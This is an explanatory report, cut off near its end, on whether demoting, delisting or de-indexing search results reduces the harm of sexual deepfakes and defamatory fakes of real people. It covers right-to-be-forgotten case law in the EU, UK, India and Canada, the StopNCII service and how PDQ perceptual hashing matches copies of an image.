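# Demoting, delisting and de-indexing synthetic images and defamatory fakes of real people: does it reduce the harm?

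## How search leads people to fake images, and what a search engine can change

Search suppression means making a web page harder to find through a search engine while the page stays online. People ask for it when they appear in fake sexual images, or when a fabricated story, photograph or recording accuses them of something they did not do (a defamatory fake). Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images, real or fake, shared without the consent of the person shown. NCII made or altered with software, including AI, is called synthetic intimate imagery, better known as sexual deepfakes.

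In an invented example, somebody copies a portrait of Irene, an accountant, from her employer's website and puts it through a nudification tool (an app or site that turns an ordinary photo into a fake nude). They post the result on a foreign site with her full name as the title. Irene writes to the site and gets no reply. Two weeks later she searches for her own name, and the fake is the third result.

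Many foreign hosts don't respond to deletion requests. In South Korea, a public body called the National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response requests deletions on behalf of victims. Jung's *Inside AI-powered fight against digital sex crimes* (2026) reports that 28.5% of the center's requests went unfulfilled in 2025, and that at least 95.5% of the sites whose servers it could locate were overseas. Overseas hosts can be in countries with working legal systems. Of 26,658 sites that Korean support workers came across while requesting deletions, 70.8% had servers in the United States, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Digital Sex Crimes*.

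### From upload to search result

Google finds nearly all the pages it lists with automatic programs called crawlers, which download pages they already know and follow the links on them to new ones. A crawler visits the foreign site's page of recent uploads and follows a link to the fake of Irene, so the page gets listed without anyone at Google choosing it. In the next step, indexing, software analyses the page's text, title, images and image descriptions, and stores the information in a very large database called the index. When someone types a query, the engine looks for matching pages in the index and ranks them, weighing hundreds of factors to decide their order.

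Google groups pages with similar content and picks the most representative one to show, but it may show the others in different circumstances. So if three sites carry the fake of Irene, hiding the page she found does not by itself hide the pages on the other two.

A name search is a search whose query is, or contains, a particular person's name. Irene's obscurity hurts her here. Perhaps thirty pages on the whole web mention her, so a page with her full name in its title has little to compete with. An actor's name matches a vast number of ordinary pages, which will tend to crowd out a fake unless the searcher adds a word that asks for one. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, ran 6,000 Google searches on 100 public figures. Of the searches that paired a name with a word for such fakes, 99.69% returned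 a site dedicated to them on the first page. Those searches were for fakes of famous people, so they don't show how often someone who types only a private person's name runs into a fake by accident, which may matter more for Irene.

### What can happen to the page

**Demotion** is ranking a page or site lower, so that it stays in the index and still appears in results but fewer people reach it. Irene's page might drop from third place to fortieth. Demotion needs no request from her, because an engine can apply it to a whole site. Google may demote a site when it finds many policy violations there, and Higham (2024) announced in *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search* that Google would demote sites with many removals for explicit fakes.

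**Delisting** removes a page from the results of certain searches, usually searches for a person's name. Its best-known legal basis is the right to be forgotten, which allows people under EU and UK data protection law to have certain results delisted from searches for their name. According to *Search engine delisting* (2026) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on EU privacy law, the content stays on the publisher's website and may still come up for other keywords. The EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) add that it also stays in the search engine's own index and cache.

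**De-indexing** is removing a page or image from a search engine's index, so that no search on that engine returns it. The EDPB guidelines treat full erasure from the index as exceptional under the right to be forgotten. For sexual images, though, Google offers both delisting and de-indexing under its own worldwide policy. Its "partial removal" matches delisting, and its "full removal" has the effect of de-indexing. Irene qualifies if she is identifiable, the image is fake and shows her nude or in a sexually explicit situation, and someone distributed it without her consent. Even then, Google may keep a newsworthy page in its results. Google reviews only the addresses she submits, although for sexual images it also tries to find duplicates. Since February 2026, she can also opt in to a filter on further explicit results in similar searches (Wong, 2026, *A simpler way to remove explicit images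 from Search*).

**Removal at source** means that the site or host publishing the content deletes it. This is the only one of the four changes that breaks links people have already shared. A search engine may keep showing an outdated result for a while afterwards, and Google lets people ask for a refresh.

| Change | Search for Irene's name | Other searches on that engine | Other search engines | The page itself |
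|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion | Appears, lower down | May appear, lower down | No change | Online |
| Delisting | Does not appear | May appear | No change | Online |
| De-indexing | Does not appear | Does not appear | No change | Online |
| Removal at source | Disappears once the engine updates | Disappears once the engine updates | Disappears once each engine updates | Deleted; saved copies survive |

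Delisting and de-indexing usually start with a request, and many people never make one. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a multinational survey, 30.9% of victim-survivors had neither reported the abuse nor told anyone about it. Making a request can also expose victims. Google reportedly passed removal requests to a research database where Korean victims' names, workplaces and phone numbers became public (Park, 2026, *Korea's Gender Ministry mulls legal action against Google*).

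### Which harms pass through search

Irene's first problem is that strangers look at the image. Some find it through search, and others follow links on the site itself, on social media or in forums. McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues (2020) interviewed 75 victim-survivors in the UK, Australia and New Zealand for *‘It’s Torture for the Soul’*, and describe each new viewing as another round of the abuse. Viewers may also act on what they see. For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Australian adults who had experienced sexual deepfake abuse. One of them, a woman given the pseudonym Ashanti, feared that men who believed such images might come after the woman shown. Suppressing the image in search results reduces this harm only to the extent that strangers use search to find it.

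A different harm occurs when someone who knows Irene, such as a recruiter, client or cousin, searches her name with no thought of fakes and finds one. Search plays its most direct role in this harm, and the EDPB guidelines give almost exactly this example, a search result that damages someone who is applying for jobs, as a reason to ask for delisting. Ashanti had the same worry when an employer mentioned background checks, because she didn't know how she would explain the image. Flynn and colleagues found that having to prove an image false was a burden specific to fakes, and Irene doesn't face it with anyone who never comes across the page. But removing the fakes from name searches would not have helped two women in the same interviews, whose relatives or colleagues learned in other ways. One woman's mother started getting messages, and another's manager followed a fake subscription account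 in her name and took it for a side business.

Search engines can do little about copies in private chats, because crawlers cannot open group chats or pages that require a login. Search may play a part at the start, if whoever first took the screenshot found the page that way, but once the picture is on forty phones, de-indexing the page does not remove those copies.

People can also keep fearing that an image will come back, even when nobody is looking at it. McGlynn and colleagues heard from many people who continuously checked pornography sites and social media for reposts. One man described checking his phone as a hidden obsession that hurt his work. Some people live with this fear after only a threat, before anyone has published anything. A returned image could surface through search, and people can also use search to check for one. An empty results page may bring Irene some relief,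 but probably not much if she knows the page with the image is still online. Ashanti said she had wanted to know that the image "was completely gone".

These interviews show what kinds of harm occur and roughly how they reach people, but not how common each one is. Very few of the 75 people McGlynn and colleagues interviewed had experienced digital alteration of their images, and all 15 of Flynn and colleagues' interviewees came from a commercial-style research panel in one country.

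### How many views remain

For the harm done by viewers, simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of what suppression can achieve:

views remaining = V × [1 − s × r × (1 − d)]

V is the number of views the page gets in some period before suppression, and s is the share of those views that come from search. Suppression reduces search arrivals by a fraction r, so r = 0.8 means that four in five stop. Some of the people who no longer arrive by search will still reach the page through a shared link or another engine, and d is the share of lost views that return this way. Displacement is the movement of viewers, posters or content to other routes or sites after one closes.

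Suppose, with invented numbers, that Irene's page gets 1,000 views a month, 600 of them through search. Suppression cuts those 600 by 80%, a loss of 480. If a quarter of the lost views, 120, return by other routes, the net loss is 360 and the page still gets 640 views a month.

The share of traffic that comes through search, s, limits how much a search engine can reduce views. Even with perfect suppression and no displacement (r = 1, d = 0), Irene's page would still get 400 views from people who never used search. If only 20% of the traffic had come through search, the original r and d would leave 880 views. The Korean removal figures can't be used to estimate s, because they measure where staff sought deletions rather than how viewers arrived. The Asia Business Daily reported that search engines account for 25.3% of that deletion work, illegal sites for 51.6% and social media for 13.5%.

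Which measure a search engine takes mostly affects r. Suppose half of the 600 search visitors typed Irene's name. Delisting can stop only those visitors, so r is at most 0.5, and with d still at 0.25 the page keeps at least 775 views. De-indexing by an engine that supplied 90% of the search visitors gives r = 0.9 and leaves 595 views. Neither figure accounts for copies on other pages, each of which has its own V, or for changes in the page's popularity that would have happened anyway.

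The formula also counts every view equally, but some viewers matter more to Irene than others, so it makes more sense to run it separately for the people she is worried about. Suppose ten acquaintances and recruiters would have seen the page in a year, nine of them by typing her name (s = 0.9). Delisting stops all nine (r = 1), and because they were not looking for a fake, none of them looks for it elsewhere (d = 0). One viewer remains. The same delisting that removed less than a quarter of all views has removed 90% of these. I would not rely on the exact numbers, but much of the disagreement over suppression depends on which of the two groups people have in mind.

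### Four positions

Supporters of hiding the results argue that a private person suffers most when people search her name, so clearing those searches gives quick relief that no foreign host can block. Others would rather block known copies by having platforms check uploads against perceptual hashes, short fingerprints of an image that stay nearly the same after small changes such as resizing. Victims can supply these hashes through services such as StopNCII. Ding and colleagues want action on the hosts and tools behind the images, since new pages replace the deleted ones. The Asia Business Daily's *Integrated Government Response Led by the Gender Equality Ministry* reported that the South Korean government has a similar plan to shut down sites that refuse to delete images or that upload them again. Those who would limit suppression point out that a mistaken or dishonest request can bury a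 true and lawful page, and that its publisher may never find out because EU rules do not generally require the search engine to tell them.

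## The case for hiding results: the right to be forgotten and searches by name

Supporters of hiding results argue that a search by name puts unrelated pages on one screen, where they read as an account of the person. A search for Irene brings together her profile on her employer's website, an old news item about a charity run and the fake on the foreign site. People who look up a stranger are often deciding something, such as whether to hire her or rent her a flat. They may not even click, because a result shows the page's title and a line or two of its text, and an image search shows the picture itself.

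Irene also has to find somebody who will act. Suppose forty sites copy the fake. Some hide who runs them, and the rest can ignore her letter as the first host did. But nearly everyone who looks up her name uses Google, which holds more than 91% of the Canadian search market, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation and recommendations concerning Google search engine service's compliance with its obligations* (2025). Google has offices, revenue and lawyers in many countries, so courts there have some power over it. Supporters add that hiding the result has little effect on everyone else, since the page stays online and people can still find it in other ways.

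Courts and regulators have considered this argument for more than a decade, mostly in cases about true stories from people's pasts and, in two long disputes, about real intimate images. None of the leading cases involved an AI-generated image, so how far they help someone like Irene depends on the judges' reasoning.

### An auction notice, a photomontage and a fine

In 1998 *La Vanguardia*, a Barcelona newspaper, printed two notices for the auction of a property belonging to Mario Costeja González, who owed social security debts. More than a decade later, a search for his name still led to the notices. EU Law Radar's *Case C-131/12, Google Spain* recounts that he asked the newspaper to stop showing them, without success. Spain's data protection agency sided with the newspaper, which had printed the notices on a ministry's orders, but upheld his complaint against Google. Google challenged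 the decision, and a Spanish court referred the dispute to the EU's highest court.

In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that Google decides why and how it gathers and displays personal data, so it has duties separate from the newspaper's. A name search gives any internet user a structured overview of a person's life that would be impossible or very hard to put together without a search engine. In the court's view, a list of results can therefore intrude on someone's privacy more than the page does, and Google's commercial interest cannot justify so serious an intrusion. The person's rights generally also outweigh the public's interest in finding the page, unless there is a particular reason to decide otherwise, such as the person's role in public life.

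The court ruled that Costeja González could win even though the newspaper had published the notices lawfully. He did not need to get them deleted first, because copies spread easily from site to site and EU law does not always bind the people who publish them. This part of the ruling helps Irene most, because her host will not answer. She also has a better claim than he had, because the fake of her was never accurate and never served a purpose. The auction notices were accurate and once served one, but the judges accepted that accurate information can become irrelevant or excessive over time.

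*Google Spain* is still good law. The EU has since included a right to erasure in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Google has delisted more than three million pages in the EU since 2014. Costeja González became famous for the auction he wanted people to forget. Judges in London and Delhi later replaced claimants' names with initials.

In 2019 the court took up four French requests that Google had refused. The French data protection authority (CNIL) had backed Google each time because it put the public's right to information first, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Key Findings From the Latest ‘Right To Be Forgotten’ Cases*. One request concerned something close to a defamatory fake. A woman known as GC had run a mayor's office and stood in a local election, and a satirical photomontage posted during the campaign showed her with the mayor and referred to an affair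 between them. By the time Google refused her request, she held neither role.

In *GC, AF, BH, ED v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés* (2019), the court ruled that the EU's restrictions on sensitive data, which cover information about people's sex lives, apply to search engines. An engine does not have to vet pages before it lists them, but *Court of Justice of the European Union* (Bouchè, 2019) explains that the engine must in principle delist pages containing such data when somebody asks. The main exception is for links that are strictly necessary for internet users' freedom of information. A sexual deepfake appears to show somebody's sex life, and it would be odd to protect Irene less because what it shows is false.

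The judges also ruled that, even when a link to an old report of criminal proceedings may stay, the search engine must arrange the results so that the person's current legal position comes first. Someone cleared in court of a fabricated accusation might prefer this to delisting, because an employer who had already heard the rumour would find the acquittal at the top.

On the same day, the court decided where Google must delist links. The CNIL had told Google in 2015 to remove delisted links from every version of its search engine worldwide. Google removed them from its European versions and blocked them in searches made in France, whichever version the user chose. The CNIL fined it €100,000. In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés* (2019), the court held that EU law does not require worldwide delisting. Many countries do not recognise the right, or balance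 it differently against free access to information. Google must delist in all the member states, and must also prevent people there from reaching the links through its other versions, or at least seriously discourage them.

The court left national authorities free to order wider delisting after weighing the interests on both sides. But the French Council of State annulled the fine in March 2020, because no French statute gave the CNIL power to order delisting worldwide. If Irene lives in France and relies on this right alone, a client in New York who searches her name will still find the page, even though a client in Lyon will not.

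### Two businessmen with old convictions

The first English trial of the right, in 2018, involved two businessmen, NT1 and NT2. Both had convictions that were spent, meaning that enough time had passed for English law to disregard them for most purposes. NT1 had gone to prison for conspiracy to account falsely, and NT2 for conspiracy to intercept communications. Each asked Google to delist reports of his crime.

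In *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (2018), Mr Justice Warby of the High Court of England and Wales refused NT1's request for delisting and granted NT2's. NT1 was still in business, had shown no remorse and had misled the court, so people who dealt with him could still use the information to protect themselves. NT2 had admitted his guilt and now did a different kind of work. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the ruling, his old offence had little relevance to judging his fitness for business, and nobody really needed a warning. The judge also found one newspaper report about him inaccurate, according to internetsussex's *PRIVACY* (2018).

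These claims depended largely on what use someone searching the name today could reasonably make of the information, as well as on its age and seriousness. A sexual deepfake gives that person no useful information. But even a successful claimant may get little. NT2 had to go through a trial to win, and he received no damages because the judge accepted that Google had taken reasonable care.

### Max Mosley and the pictures that kept coming back

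All of these claims concerned particular links, but in Max Mosley's case the links kept changing. In 2008 the *News of the World*, a British tabloid, published secretly filmed images of Mosley, then president of Formula One's governing body, the FIA, at a sadomasochistic orgy. He sued the paper for breach of privacy and won £60,000. By then the images had spread too widely for him to realistically pursue every site, according to The Drum's *Max Mosley takes European privacy battle against Google to courts in Paris* (2013). Rupp's *LG Hamburg Orders Google to Filter Search Results* (2014) reports that he took successful court action in 23 countries and asked Google several times to prevent the pictures from spreading, but they kept appearing in its results.

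Google was willing to remove addresses that Mosley reported, but the same photograph could appear at another address the next day. So he asked courts in Paris and Hamburg for an order that would cover the photographs wherever they appeared.

In November 2013, a Paris court ordered Google to filter nine photographs out of its results and awarded Mosley €1 in damages. Google called the ruling troubling because it would have to build a filter, and said its existing removal process was an effective way to help him, as Index on Censorship's *French court orders Google to filter Mosley photos* (2013) reported. EU law forbids courts to give internet intermediaries a general duty to monitor what passes through them, but French law let judges order targeted, temporary monitoring. The Paris court held that its order met this rule because it covered only nine known photographs and lasted five years.

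The Hamburg court ruled for Mosley in January 2014 in a case over six photographs. It found that Google shared responsibility because the company kept displaying them after he complained. The order covered only Google's German site, according to *Google must wipe ex-Formula One boss orgy photos, German court orders* (2014).

A filter suited Mosley's pictures unusually well. They came from a secret recording of him having sex, so a new page was very unlikely to make publishing them lawful, and software could act on a match without anyone reading the page. The same is true of most sexual deepfakes, but much less so of a fabricated news story, which other pages may quote to refute it. Mosley also had a fixed set of photographs to list. Somebody with a nudification tool can make a new fake of Irene every day, and an order listing nine known images does not cover new ones.

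Neither ruling settled the law, because Mosley and Google reached a settlement in May 2015, before an appeal court had ruled on either order.

### Mrs X in Delhi

Ten years after the Paris ruling, an Indian judge issued a broader order. The petitioner, whom the court called Mrs X, had met a man through social media. By her account, he took explicit pictures of her, copied others from her phone, extorted money and jewellery from her, and posted the pictures on pornographic sites and on a YouTube channel in her name. She complained to Google and Microsoft without success. After she went to court, Google de-indexed the addresses she supplied, but new copies kept appearing. In March 2022 the police arrested the man and found more than 83,000 explicit photographs of various women on one laptop. The judge said her own petition no longer served a purpose, but he continued the case so that other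 victims would not have to return to the authorities for every copy.

In *Mrs X v Union of India and Ors* (2023), the Delhi High Court rejected Google and Microsoft's argument that, because they did not host the material, the court should direct its orders at the publishers. The judge reasoned that search engines connect people to the material and can cut that connection, and that there is no public interest in such images continuing to exist. He called it "unconscionable" to make a victim search the internet for every copy of the images of her abuse.

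He took the free-speech objection seriously and agreed that a duty to filter proactively could do more harm than good. But he distinguished new material from copies. Once a victim has reported an image, or a court has ordered its removal, an engine that looks for duplicates is only acting on that report or order. He therefore directed search engines to use hash-matching tools like those already used against child abuse images. He also barred them from insisting on the address of each new copy of an image that a court has already ordered them to remove. They had to meet the deadlines in India's internet rules, then 24 hours for intimate images, or lose their protection from liability.

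The judge overstated the effect of de-indexing when he wrote that it makes material almost impossible to reach without its web address. Google's lawyer had told him that people could still find the images through other search engines. Pornographic sites also have visitors who never search for a name. Google and Microsoft disputed his view of the technology when they appealed, saying that their search engines could not detect and remove such images automatically without specific addresses.

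In *Google LLC v Mrs X & Ors* (2024), two appeal judges at the Delhi High Court told the companies to raise the technical point with the original judge in a request for review, and allowed them to revive the appeals if he turned them down. The judges did not decide who was right, and their order neither suspended nor overturned the 2023 directions. In July 2025, in another woman's case, the Delhi High Court (2025) ordered action on the web addresses she had reported and on identical images, and Google de-indexed the listed addresses.

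Indian courts have since extended the idea to people whose cases don't involve intimate images. In May 2026 a Delhi judge recognised a right to be forgotten for people such as those acquitted in court. He directed search engines and legal databases to remove their names from search while leaving the court record intact, as the Supreme Court Observer's *When a name becomes a sentence* explains. One legal database appealed, and in August the appeal judges worried that people would struggle to find judgments if they could search only by details of the case, according to the Hindustan Times' *Disabling name-based court record searches may pose 'herculean' challenge* (2026).

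### A dropped charge in Canada

The Canadian case shows in the most detail how a name search can harm someone. Years earlier, police had charged a person with failing to disclose their HIV status to a sexual partner. Prosecutors dropped the charge soon afterwards because the health authority was satisfied that the person posed no current risk to public health. Most of the news articles never mentioned this, and several appeared at the top of the first page of results for the person's name. The complainant's representative said a landlord invited the complainant back to see a flat, then punched them down a flight of stairs while shouting that he did not rent to rapists. A co-worker tried to get the complainant fired over their search results.

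These accounts come from one person, but the privacy commissioner's office accepted them and noted that they match other reports of discrimination and violence against people with HIV in Canada. A landlord who believed a fabricated arrest report might react to Irene in much the same way.

Google argued for years that the privacy statute did not cover its search engine, but lost in the Federal Court in 2021 and on appeal in 2023. In August 2025 the commissioner's office found that Google had broken the law by displaying the articles in searches for the complainant's name, and recommended that it delist them. The office relied on a rule that a company may use personal information only for purposes a reasonable person would find appropriate.

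Another part of the finding supported Google, and it matters to victims of defamatory fakes. The duty to keep personal information accurate covers only what the search results display, so Google does not break it by showing a result that faithfully reproduces a false page. The falsehood counts only later, when somebody weighs the harm against the public interest.

Google refused to delist, wanting courts to decide first whether the statute includes such a right and whether the right is compatible with the constitutional guarantee of free expression. The Centre for Free Expression (2026) noted that Canada has no explicit right of this kind and that one might conflict with the guarantee. The commissioner cannot issue binding orders, so his office applied to the Federal Court, as it announced on August 28, 2026 in *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026). Google said it welcomed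 the chance to have these questions answered, according to The Canadian Press' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court*. In the application, the office also asks Google to remove related text from its AI Mode where necessary.

### How to weigh a request

The European and Canadian tests differ in detail, but a decision-maker can work through both in much the same order.

1. Check that the results appear in a search for the person's name and that the page is about that person, rather than someone who shares the name.
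2. Work out what harm the link between the name and the page causes or is likely to cause. Sexual images, health information and risks to someone's safety weigh heavily.
3. Ask what people who search the name would lose without the page. The Canadian office insisted that the page's general value is beside the point here. Articles about HIV prosecutions can inform a public debate without turning up whenever a landlord looks up one tenant.
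4. Compare the two. *Google Spain* gives the person the advantage as a general rule, and under the GDPR the search engine has to show compelling reasons to keep a result. In Canada, the harm must be significant and must outweigh the public interest.
5. Pick the narrowest measure that deals with the harm. The Canadian office considered demotion and rejected it, because even an article on a later page of results could still cause significant harm. It also noted that de-indexing would be much broader than delisting.

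The Canadian office lists seven factors for the third step, which overlap heavily with lists in the EU, the UK and Quebec. The table applies the Canadian factors to a sexual deepfake of Irene and to one of a serving government minister.

| Factor | Irene | The minister |
|---|---|---|
| Public figure? | No | Yes |
| Working or private life? | Private | Private |
| Adult or child? | Adult | Adult |
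| Criminal charge that led to a conviction? | None | None |
| Accurate and up to date? | No, the image is fake | No, the image is fake |
| Does a current debate need the link to the name? | No | Not for the image, but perhaps for news reports about it |
| Time since publication | Short | Short |

Irene's request is easy to decide. The harm is serious, and only her age and the recent date lean towards keeping the page. A recent date usually favours a publisher because fresh news tends to matter more, but a new fake isn't news about Irene.

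The minister should also be able to get the page with the image delisted. Voters have a strong interest in how she does her job, but they learn nothing about that from an invented sex scene. News reports about the fake should stay in the results for her name. If a rival's campaign spread it, voters need to be able to find out who did so and that the image is false, and searching for her name is the obvious way to do that. Satire is harder to judge. The photomontage of GC contained a claim about a candidate during an election, but her argument for delisting became stronger once she had left politics.

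The test gives no clear answer when people disagree about whether the material is fake. Voters have a strong interest in a recording of the minister taking a bribe if it is real, and almost none if it is fabricated. *TU and RE v Google*, a 2022 ruling by the EU court, deals with what the person requesting delisting must prove.

A person can win under this test and still benefit little from delisting. Delisting protects Irene well against recruiters, who were not looking for a fake. The minister's legal claim is nearly as good, but delisting may do much less for her, because many of those who find her fake will have been looking for one, and they can drop her name from the query or switch to another search engine.

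### One person, one address, one territory

Delisting removes a page only from searches for the name of the person who asked. If the foreign site shows Irene next to a colleague, the colleague has to make her own request. A search for Irene's employer and job title, without her name, can still lead to the page. The Canadian office tried to close part of this gap by recommending that Google delist the articles from searches for all or part of the complainant's name.

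Most requests also cover one address at a time. If the fake sits at twelve addresses and Irene worries about three search engines, she needs 36 removals, and each new copy adds three more. The Mosley orders and the Delhi directions were attempts to avoid these repeated requests, and Google voluntarily reduces the need for some of them by searching for duplicates of reported sexual images. Matching software offers little help against a defamatory article that somebody has reworded.

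The territorial limit affects the two kinds of fake differently. Google's policy on sexual images applies worldwide, so Irene can avoid the European limits if Google accepts that her case fits the policy. Someone accused of fraud in a fabricated news story has no such policy to use and will often depend on local law. Courts also limit which claims they will hear. A doctor asked the Delhi High Court to make Google disable searches for his name worldwide in connection with one court record (Sharma, 2026). In November 2026 the judge, Sharma, held that a state's High Court does not gain power over such a claim merely because people there can read the record online (Thapliyal, 2026, *Mere Online Accessibility Of Judicial Order Can't Confer Territorial Jurisdiction*).

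Delisting can be quick only if the search company agrees to it. Google can grant an ordinary request without involving a court, but the process takes longer when it refuses. The Canadian complainant asked for help in 2017, and by late August 2026 Google was still refusing to delist the articles.

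## The case for blocking known copies by image fingerprint

Even if Irene gets all 36 removals for the fake's twelve addresses, a stranger who saved the picture can post it at a thirteenth the next day. Supporters of image fingerprinting think software should do the job that companies have left to her. They argue that once she has reported the picture, a company could recognise it at any new address without waiting for her to find it.

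The UK government has accepted much of this argument. In its *Explanatory memorandum* (2026) to Parliament, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote that complaints systems "cannot sufficiently address the harm", even where companies respond properly to every complaint. The Revenge Porn Helpline, a British support service, reported 20,841 images for removal in 2025, a third more than the year before. SWGfL, the charity that runs the helpline, says in *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse* that 94% of the content came down, but removal requests only cover the copies that people report.

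### One submission through StopNCII

SWGfL also runs StopNCII, which it developed with Meta. According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, the image can be real or fake, but it must be nude or sexual and show the person submitting it. That person must have been an adult at the time and must have access to a copy. Images of under-18s go to a separate service called Take It Down (not to be confused with the US Take It Down Act).

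On her phone, Irene selects the fake she found, or a screenshot cropped to the picture, and software on the phone computes a hash. Only the hash goes to StopNCII, and the picture stays where it is. She receives a case number to use with a PIN. StopNCII cannot recover either if she loses it, because it does not collect names or phone numbers. She can then delete the picture, since the hash works without it.

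StopNCII shares the hash with its partner companies, including any that join later. By the service's third anniversary, people had created more than a million hashes, according to SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect Over 1,000,000 Images Online*, and the partners included Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Reddit. Reddit said it regularly copies the hashes into its own database and scans new posts against them.

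When a partner finds a match, it decides what to do under its own policy, so one platform might delete the fake of Irene while another, with a narrower definition of an intimate image, leaves it up. Irene can see on a dashboard whether a platform has blocked the picture. She can withdraw her case, but partners reserve the right to keep enforcing their policies against an image they already know about.

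StopNCII works only on its partners' platforms and does not cover encrypted messaging, so it cannot block the copies on forty phones. The foreign host that ignored Irene's letter also has no obvious reason to join. Supporters therefore want search engines to take part. An engine could compare the pictures it finds on the host's pages with her hash and hide the matches without the host's cooperation. If all three engines did so, one submission could replace her 36 requests and cover the thirteenth address too.

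### How PDQ compares two pictures

StopNCII uses two perceptual hashes for photographs, PDQ and PhotoDNA. Facebook published PDQ's code in 2019, and in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) the company credited an older method, pHash, as an inspiration. Documentation for one version of PDQ on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, lists the steps:

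1. Shrink the picture to at most 512 × 512 pixels.
2. Discard the colours and keep only the brightness of each pixel.
3. Smooth the result and reduce it to a grid of 64 × 64 brightness values.
4. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns running from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. Keep the 256 numbers (16 × 16) that measure the broad patterns.
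5. Find the median of the 256 numbers. Write 1 for each number above it and 0 for each of the others.

Leaving out a constant, the fourth step computes

C(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ B(x, y) · cos[π(2x + 1)u / 128] · cos[π(2y + 1)v / 128]

where B(x, y) is the brightness at column x and row y of the grid, and u and v are the number of half-waves that fit across and down the picture. A large positive or negative C means that the picture contains a lot of that pattern. Resizing or compressing a photograph mostly disturbs its fine detail, which the algorithm has already thrown away, so few of the 256 numbers cross the median and few bits change.

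To compare two hashes, a computer counts the positions where they differ. This count, the Hamming distance, runs from 0 to 256. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, a test for the Australian Federal Police, treated a distance of 30 or less as a match, while PDQ's own documentation gives 31 or less. The two thresholds are nearly equivalent because the distance is almost always even, so 31 hardly ever occurs. Splitting the numbers at the median gives an ordinary picture's hash 128 ones and 128 zeros, so if three ones become zeros in a copy, three zeros must have become ones.

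A second site might post the fake of Irene at one and a half times its original size. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, made the same change to 250,000 photographs. On average, 0.0237 of the fingerprint's bits changed, or about 6 of 256. That is well under the limit of 31, so the software reports a match.

The next picture on the site is an unrelated photo of a beach, so each bit of its hash has about a 50% chance of matching the same bit of Irene's. McKeown and Buchanan compared some 50 million random pairs of photographs and found that their hashes differed by an average of 128 bits, exactly half the total, with a standard deviation of about 8. The beach photo's hash will probably differ from the fake's by 112 to 144 bits, far too many for a match.

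| Picture compared with the original | Average share of bits that differ | Average distance in bits | Usual result at 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily compressed copy | 0.0094 | 2.4 | Match |
| Copy enlarged to 150% | 0.0237 | 6.1 | Match |
| Thumbnail of 96 × 96 pixels | 0.0721 | 18.5 | Match |
| Unrelated picture | 0.5000 | 128 | No match |

These are averages, and both kinds of mistake can happen. The closest of the 50 million random pairs differed in only 10 bits, which would count as a match. The two images may have been shots of the same scene, since McKeown and Buchanan removed only exact duplicates from their collection.

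Dalins and colleagues tested material closer to real use than holiday photographs. They converted 225,887 child abuse images from ten police investigations to other file formats. Of these, 99.96% stayed within the threshold, and nearly 95% kept exactly the same hash.

### PhotoDNA and MD5

Microsoft's PhotoDNA does the same job as PDQ, but outsiders know much less about how well it works. When Dalins and colleagues wrote, using it required a licence, which Microsoft largely limited to organisations dealing with child abuse material. McKeown and Buchanan left it out of their tests because they could not readily obtain it. Microsoft later gave StopNCII a version that people can run on their own devices. StopNCII's *FAQ* describes its algorithms as open source, which is true of PDQ but not of PhotoDNA.

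For video, StopNCII uses MD5, a cryptographic hash computed from the file's bytes. Identical files always get the same hash, but changing one byte produces a completely different one, so the distance between two hashes doesn't show how similar the videos are. If a site converts a fake video of Irene to another format on upload, the MD5 hash changes even though the video looks the same.

StopNCII suggests hashing a few screenshots along with the video, because sites usually display a still picture with each video. This may help more on a search engine than elsewhere, since people see the still in the results. It will fail if the site uses a frame that Irene did not hash.

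Facebook released a better, perceptual method for matching videos alongside PDQ. It matched every test video after Dalins and colleagues lowered the videos' data rate, but its full hash takes up 258 kilobytes per video, compared with 16 bytes for MD5.

### Bing and Google

Bing was the first search engine to join StopNCII, according to SWGfL's *Microsoft Bing Becomes First Search Engine to Partner with StopNCII.org*. It has used StopNCII's hashes since September 2024, and Microsoft was still calling this a pilot 20 months later. In *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery*, from May 2026, Microsoft announced that it had extended the use of "validated" StopNCII hashes to Teams Free, OneDrive and Xbox, but did not explain what validation involves. The extension could reach copies in stored files and chats, which search engines cannot crawl. Microsoft also promised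 human review of reported cases and a way for users to appeal.

Google took longer, promising on September 17, 2025 to begin using StopNCII's hashes "over the next few months" to find and remove images that break its policy (Hunt, *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search*, 2025). Advocates considered the move significant but overdue (The Star, *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images*, 2025).

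It is unclear whether Google now does this matching. When Wong announced Google's new removal tool in February 2026, five months after the promise, she did not mention StopNCII. STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* reports that Google told ITV News in May that its protections included hash matching. But Google was already looking for duplicates of images that people had reported to it directly, and may have meant that.

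Most people who look up Irene use Google, so the difference matters to her. Until Google confirms that it uses StopNCII's hashes, she would be unwise to rely on StopNCII instead of Google's own form. StopNCII advises people whose images are already online to report them to the platforms first, and to add the hashes to guard against future uploads.

### Ofcom's measure for search engines

Since September 30, 2026, UK regulation has given search engines a reason to match images. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, announced the change in May in *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) and said it wanted companies to use a database at least as good as StopNCII's. The measure for search engines, ICS C8, appears in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026).

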